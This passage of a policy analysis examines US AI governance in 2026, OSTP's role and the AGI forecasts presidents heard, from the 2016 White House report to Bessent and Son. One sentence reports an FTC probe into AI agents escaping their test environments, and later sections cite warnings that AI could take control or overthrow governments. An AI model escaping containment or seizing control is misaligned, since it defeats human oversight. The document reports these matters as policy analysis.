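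Officials expect to rely heavily on outside audits and reports to company boards to limit AI risks. Kupor and others believe these have serious consequences under securities law, the rules on what companies tell investors, and could be about as effective as regulation. That might work for risks that would hurt shareholders, but investors have less reason to care about damage that falls mainly on other people, such as a false murder tip.

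The accord's weakness became obvious within two weeks, when the Force's leaders demanded that companies report every incident. They cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies but didn't say what would happen to a company that refused. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) described the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

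Individual members of the Force do have real powers. Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. He was also present when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord. Companies might therefore take the Force's requests more seriously, but they may also be less open with officials who are investigating them.

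### Has the White House bypassed its science office?

Kratsios isn't one of the Force's four leaders, and he isn't named in the reporting on its other members. The other members were expected to include Vance, Bessent, Hegseth and Condoleezza Rice, who was secretary of state under George W. Bush. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also reported that Vance and Bessent would take part. These lists may be incomplete, so Kratsios could be a member, but no public source confirms this or describes any work OSTP does directly for the Force.

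The rest of the reporting from 2026 also suggests that others have bypassed him. Axios left him off its June list of the people running AI policy. He does not appear in accounts of the calls on 20 May, Amazon's warning to Bessent or the response to Anthropic in October. Trump's order of 29 September did require him to make a submission to Congress within 60 days, but the order only changed the government's name for AI, so the task probably didn't call for much scientific judgment.

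A more favourable interpretation is that OSTP supplies the technical work while better-known officials coordinate and argue. OSTP led the writing of the AI Action Plan. Kratsios learned about the Hugging Face attack within two days of OpenAI's announcement, and three senior CAISSI officials may now report partly to him. In September, Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) described tensions between the Commerce Department and "the White House's tech policy shop", which probably means OSTP. If so, the tensions suggest that OSTP had some influence, because Commerce would otherwise have had little reason to quarrel with it.

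Where we know who did the technical work, it was usually someone outside OSTP. Amazon's researchers found the flaw that led to the June export controls, Hugging Face analysed the July attack, and Anthropic investigated its own models. The voluntary reviews of new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took place within the Commerce Department. OSTP was never likely to produce this evidence itself. It could have explained to Trump what the evidence meant, but there is little public sign that it did.

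The view that OSTP is bypassed therefore fits the urgent decisions of 2026 better, while the more favourable view fits its slower work, such as the Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, where Kratsios doesn't have to win an argument with Wiles or Sacks. Journalists may also have missed some of Kratsios's influence, because they are more likely to hear about a quarrel than a routine briefing.

Kratsios's absence from the quarrels could help him, because officials on different sides might accept his judgment on a technical dispute. But when the Force wanted a report on AI risks, Sacks got the job of leading it.

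## What presidents have been told about whether AGI is feasible

OSTP published its clearest forecast of AGI in October 2016, when its director wrote that human-level AI was very unlikely within 20 years. President Obama said something similar that month and credited his science advisers. Neither Prabhakar nor Kratsios is publicly known to have made a comparable forecast. Officials' boldest claims about AGI have since come from a national security aide, a White House AI adviser from Silicon Valley and the Treasury secretary, who don't agree with one another. Trump has heard at least one forecast in person, from an investor who was raising money to build data centres.

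### The 2016 report

On 12 October 2016 the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Ed Felten, a computer scientist and then a deputy chief technology officer at OSTP, co-chaired the subcommittee that produced it. The subcommittee's members came from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, and seven White House offices.

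*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* defines AGI, which it also calls "General AI", as a future system that seems at least as intelligent as a person across all cognitive tasks. Its forecast for AGI appears in three places and differs each time.

| Where it appears | Forecast | Earliest date it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Covering letter from John Holdren, the science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer | "Very unlikely" in the next 20 years | Any date, but probably after 2036 |
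| Main text | Not "for at least decades" | About 2036 |
| Footnote to the main text | Experts' dates range from 2030 to centuries away | 2030 |

The main text describes its claim that AGI was decades away as the consensus of private-sector experts. The footnote contradicts this, because at least one expert must have named 2030, which was only 14 years away. A reader who skipped the footnote would not have learned that experts disagreed by centuries. Holdren and Smith's letter is the best of the three versions, because "very unlikely" allows some chance that AGI would arrive early.

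*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* concluded that worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the worries were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund research on more distant ones.

This was a sensible way to avoid depending on a forecast, and some of the people most worried about AGI liked the report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, called it "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) because it recommended research on long-term capabilities. But the argument works only while AGI is far away. A president who expected AGI in three years would probably want to secure the leading laboratories and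 talk to China first, and fixing the privacy problems of 2016 would not lead to either.

### Where "at least decades" came from

Before the report came out, OSTP held five public workshops with universities and other groups, and its June 2016 request for comments drew 161 responses. But the report doesn't name the private-sector experts behind the consensus or cite a survey to support it, so readers can't trace the forecast to particular people.

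This advice matched what prominent researchers were saying at the time. At a New York University symposium in January 2016, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who later served on Biden's PCAST, cautioned that human-level AI might be quite far off, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2016). Bart Selman of Cornell was more optimistic, saying that a good number of researchers could imagine systems covering perhaps 90% of human intelligence "within a few decades". Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London thought the public was wrong to believe either that general AI was a couple of years away or that it would never happen.

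The field was less sure than Holdren and Smith. AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2016 gave, on average, a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45. The chance within 20 years must have been above 10%, and outperforming people at everything is a harder test than matching them at cognitive tasks. "Very unlikely" was therefore too strong, though "unlikely" would have been fair. The survey's results came out only after the report, so the drafters couldn't have used them, but they could have run their own survey.

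The drafters based their view partly on AI researchers' long record of excessive optimism. Herb Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. The drafters also pointed out that decades of attempts to build general AI out of narrow systems had made little headway, and that each application seemed to need its own methods. They warned against assuming that a machine good at one task would soon be good at many.

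These were good reasons in 2016, when the best-known AI system could beat a world champion at Go but do nothing else. But the drafters also had evidence pointing the other way, and wrote elsewhere in the report that progress since about 2010 had surprised experts. On a popular test of image recognition, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. So experts had recently been too pessimistic, but the drafters mentioned only the optimists' mistakes when they explained their forecast.

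### What Obama said

Obama discussed AGI in an interview that WIRED published in the same month as the report. He distinguished specialised AI from the general AI of science fiction. He said his impression, "based on talking to my top science advisers", was that general AI was "still a reasonably long way away".

This is the best public example of a feasibility judgment reaching a president through his science advisers. Researchers held a view, OSTP's staff collected it, Holdren signed a version of it, and Obama repeated the main point and credited his advisers. Obama's version has no date or probability, but his advisers may have given him both, since people tend to simplify in magazine interviews.

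Obama also heard about the minority view during the interview, from the other guest, Joi Ito, who ran the MIT Media Lab. Ito said a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years, but he thought it would need a dozen or two breakthroughs first. He suggested watching for those breakthroughs, and Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. Ito's suggestion is more useful to a president than a date, because a president can check whether the breakthroughs are happening.

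The subcommittee that wrote the report had a similar idea, as part of its job was to watch for important AI milestones in the United States and abroad. If a later OSTP had published an updated forecast every two years or so, presidents would have had a record of how expert opinion was changing. Biden took office a little over four years after the report, and a science adviser who still relied on it in 2022 would have served him badly.

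### How the 2016 forecast has held up

Holdren and Smith's 20-year forecast runs until October 2036, so nobody can say yet that it was wrong, but recent progress makes it look much less likely to hold.

Some of the best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Most of the tasks are in software. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

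Going from 27 hours to 2,000, roughly a year of full-time work, would take a little over six more doublings. At METR's rate, that would happen in about 22 months, in autumn 2028. The trend could slow before then, the tasks are mostly in software, and a model that fails half the time would be a poor substitute for an employee. But a president would still learn a lot from these measurements about whether AGI was three years away or thirty, and they didn't exist in 2016.

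Expert forecasts have changed as well. The AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Even Erdil, who doesn't expect full automation until about 2040, sees a one in five chance of something beyond the 2016 definition of AGI seven years before Holdren and Smith's 20 years end.

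Paul Christiano, former head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), is more alarmed. In November, Patel (2026) reported in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. These three people are not representative, since a podcast host chose them partly for their strong views. Still, Christiano has worked on AI safety in the government's own testing unit, and a science adviser could easily call him.

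The earliest date in the 2016 footnote, 2030, is now a common forecast for AGI. The text above the footnote has held up much less well, especially its reasoning about narrow AI. The drafters thought that each application needed its own methods, but within a few years a single kind of model could translate, write software and answer questions about law. Few people saw that coming, which is a good reason to reassess regularly whether AGI is feasible.

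### What Biden and his advisers said

Biden talked more about the speed of technological change than about AGI. When he announced AI companies' voluntary commitments in July 2023, he said that technology would change more in the next ten years, or even the next few, than in the last 50. He called this "an astounding revelation to me", so someone had evidently told him about it. In his farewell address in January 2025, he described AI as "the most consequential technology of our time, perhaps of all time". Neither remark indicates when AGI might arrive.

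Prabhakar isn't publicly known to have said when AGI might arrive or how likely it was, though she had plenty of chances as science adviser during the two years when AI became a major public issue. She may have thought a date would be guesswork, or would distract from the fraud and discrimination that AI was already making easier. Either would be a respectable reason for keeping quiet in public, but a poor one for not discussing the question with Biden. Nobody outside the White House knows whether she discussed it with him.

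Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, made the clearest public statement by a serving Biden official in an October 2024 speech marking the national security memorandum on AI. He said the government had to prepare for the whole range of possibilities for AI in 2025, 2027, 2030 and later. Sullivan was honest to include near dates and to admit that officials didn't know which path AI would take, but an estimate of how likely each path was would have helped Biden more.

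In March 2025, six weeks after he left office, Ben Buchanan discussed AGI on The Ezra Klein Show, in an episode titled *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. He didn't love the term, but he expected extraordinarily capable systems that fit it to arrive within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. He didn't know whether anyone would quite meet the usual definition, a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can, within four years.

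Buchanan's view is therefore more cautious than the episode's title. It was also well grounded, because he had followed the scaling research for years and models had improved about as fast as that research suggested. Progress since then fits his forecast, which runs to January 2029. He was Biden's special adviser on AI until January 2025, so he could have told the president the same thing, but no public source shows that he did.

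### Sacks and Krishnan against imminent AGI

Two of Trump's advisers took the opposite view in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was a more ordinary improvement than the huge leap many people had hoped for. Sacks rejected the idea that one model would race ahead to AGI. Sriram Krishnan went further and called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong".

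Krishnan's claim was mistaken even on the evidence available that month. A disappointing release can make AGI within a year or two less likely, but it can't rule it out. GPT-5 also wasn't much of a disappointment by METR's measure. Its time horizon was a little over two hours, roughly twice that of the best model in March. The best model's horizon has since grown about twelvefold, though the comparison is rough because METR has changed some of its tasks.

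Sacks's narrower claim has proved more accurate. Several companies still have models of similar ability, and none has pulled far ahead. But people who heard both men could easily have concluded that AGI itself no longer needed to be considered. Krishnan and Sacks were working on the administration's AI policy at the time and had good political reasons to want that conclusion, because the prospect of imminent AGI is one of the main arguments for regulating AI companies.

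Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a paper by Kokotajlo and colleagues that describes how superintelligence might arrive within a few years. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue. The exchange doesn't show what he thought of the forecast or whether he mentioned it to Trump.

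### Kratsios in public

Kratsios often speaks about AI but rarely about AGI. His public remarks are mostly about who should lead in AI and who should make the rules.

| Date | Occasion | What he said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | UN Security Council | The UN would not dictate American AI policy |
| February 2026 | AI summit in New Delhi | The future is "to be built, not awaited" |
| June 2026 | White House awards for students | AI is "a magical technology" that needs to be demystified |
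| September 2026 | UN Security Council | Worries about control are no reason to pause |
| October 2026 | Interview with Tyler Cowen | An AI revolution is under way, and scientists must adapt |

The first of these comes closest to a long-range forecast. *Kratsios On AI*, an approving article from the Lexington Institute, a Washington think tank, summarizes Kratsios as telling the Security Council that the United States would lead the world in AI in perpetuity. That sounds more like a promise than a prediction. Nobody can know who will lead in AI in 2050, and the following June Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months.

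In New Delhi, Kratsios praised Vance for trying a year earlier to move the discussion of AI "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He made his remark about a magical technology to prize-winning students (IANS, *AI must be demystified, says White House official*, 2026). It would be unfair to expect a technical assessment at either event.

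On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Sam Altman told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent", as Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported.

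Kratsios replied that such worries were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to set up new global bodies to constrain it, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He warned that discussions between countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

There are decent arguments for Kratsios's position. A global regulator could be slow, and China might ignore it. But whether a pause is justified depends on how large the danger is and how soon it might arrive. A 1% chance of losing control of AI in 2050 and a 30% chance in 2028 call for very different policies. Kratsios was the science adviser of the country where Altman and Amodei build their models, and he could have said whether he thought they were right. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the same meeting that he thought Altman and Amodei were right.

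A month later, Kratsios gave a long interview to the economist Tyler Cowen in the New York Times. Donovan took four main claims from it. Three were about how the country funds and organises science, and the fourth was that an AI revolution is under way and people in science must change to stay relevant. Kratsios expressed the same view in his July report to Trump. It suggests that he expects AI to become much more capable, but not how capable or when.

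### The August 2026 strategy

OSTP came a little closer to a judgment on timing in the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August. In a list of trends, OSTP wrote that there was still "significant uncertainty" about what "some rapidly evolving technologies" would mean for national security, and when. The CHIPS and Science Act requires OSTP's director to send Congress such a strategy after each new national security strategy.

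OSTP didn't say which technologies it meant, but AI is very probably one of them, because on the next page OSTP calls military AI a "rapidly evolving area". If so, this is OSTP's most candid recent statement about AI's future. It is true but too vague to use. A general who read it would learn that the timing was uncertain, but not whether the range was 2027 to 2035 or 2030 to 2100.

OSTP names AI and autonomy, submarine warfare, and space as its three priority areas for the battlefield. It aims for "clear technological superiority" in submarine warfare and space, but only "competitive advantage" in AI. OSTP may have chosen the weaker phrase because it doubts that the United States can stay far ahead of China in AI, which would fit the small gaps that CAISI measured that summer. Or the drafters may just have wanted to vary their wording. The weaker phrase seems inconsistent with Trump's aim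 of "global AI dominance", and Congress could reasonably ask Kratsios which of the two he expects.

### Does "super intelligence" make a claim about capability?

Trump renamed AI in an order of 29 September 2026, and the White House announced that he was inaugurating an era. The announcement sounds like a claim that superintelligence in the ordinary sense, AI far better than people at nearly everything, has arrived.

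The order is much better understood as a change of name. The new term covers the same systems as the old one, including spam filters and mail-sorting software, so it doesn't indicate how capable any of them is. The most likely reason for the change is one Trump gave 14 months earlier, when he launched the AI Action Plan in July 2025. He said he couldn't stand the word "artificial", because the technology was really "genius", and asked for a new name. This was an opinion about a word, though it suggests he is impressed by the technology.

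Reporters were already writing about "super intelligence" at the UN a week before the order made the phrase official, as in the Associated Press' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026).

The new name creates a problem for Trump's advisers. If Kratsios wanted to warn Trump that superintelligence might arrive by 2029, he would have to explain that he didn't mean what the government calls superintelligence, which has existed for decades. An aide shortening the memo could easily cut that explanation. An adviser would do better to avoid the word and describe what the system could do, such as run a company without help or design a better version of itself.

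### Bessent's year to 18 months

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most definite timeline of any serving member of Trump's cabinet. In a Wall Street Journal interview published on 24 April 2026, he said AI would define people's lives across the board in "a year, maybe 18 months", according to the blog post *U.S. Treasury Secretary Bessent On A.I* (2026). That would be between April and October 2027.

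Bessent may not have been talking about AGI. Electricity and smartphones define people's lives too, and AI could do the same while remaining much worse than people at many tasks. More than a billion people already use AI, and his forecast is worded so loosely that he will probably be able to say in late 2027 that it came true.

The interview came out a week after Bessent met Amodei during the alarm over Mythos, so Bessent may well have been repeating what he had heard from the industry. He might also have formed his own view after a frightening month. There is no public sign that he checked the timeline with OSTP.

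By October Bessent had become impatient with warnings. Stan (2026) reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that Bessent told Axios that AI laboratories must own their risks and that alarmism without solutions isn't leadership. Bessent also said the United States would propose a system with China for warning each other about AI incidents. A president first needs to know whether a warning is accurate, and it can be accurate even if the person giving it has no solution. It is still fair to ask company chiefs for solutions.

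### What presidents are known to have heard

Most of these statements are public, so they are only weak evidence of what advisers told the president. An official may say something on a podcast that he never told the president, or tell the president something he never says publicly.

| Date | Speaker and post | View of AGI or AI's future | Did a president hear it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | John Holdren, OSTP director | Human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years | Very probably. Obama cited his science advisers for a similar view |
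| October 2016 | Joi Ito, MIT | Needs a dozen or two breakthroughs | Yes, in a joint interview |
| October 2024 | Jake Sullivan, national security adviser | Prepare for every path to 2030 and beyond | Not known |
| January 2025 | Masayoshi Son, head of SoftBank | AGI "very, very soon" | Yes, at the White House |
| March 2025 | Ben Buchanan, former White House adviser | Something close to AGI, quite likely by January 2029 | Not known |
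| August 2025 | Sriram Krishnan, White House AI adviser | Imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" | Not known |
| April 2026 | Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary | AI defines our lives within about 18 months | Not known |
| August 2026 | OSTP, strategy for Congress | Timing of some technologies uncertain | Not known |

Son's forecast is the only one that Trump definitely heard. On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump hosted Son, Sam Altman and Larry Ellison at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon", and that artificial superintelligence would follow and solve problems people had never imagined solving. Altman talked at the event about building AGI in the United States, and had told Bloomberg earlier that month that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term.

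SoftBank and OpenAI needed investors, electricity and permits for a project that made sense mainly if AGI was near, so Son and Altman had an obvious reason to sound certain. They may still turn out to be right, and their view was closer to Buchanan's than to Krishnan's. Trump needed someone to tell him afterwards how strong the evidence was and who disagreed. But OSTP had no confirmed director when he heard the forecast, and the Senate didn't confirm Kratsios until two months later.
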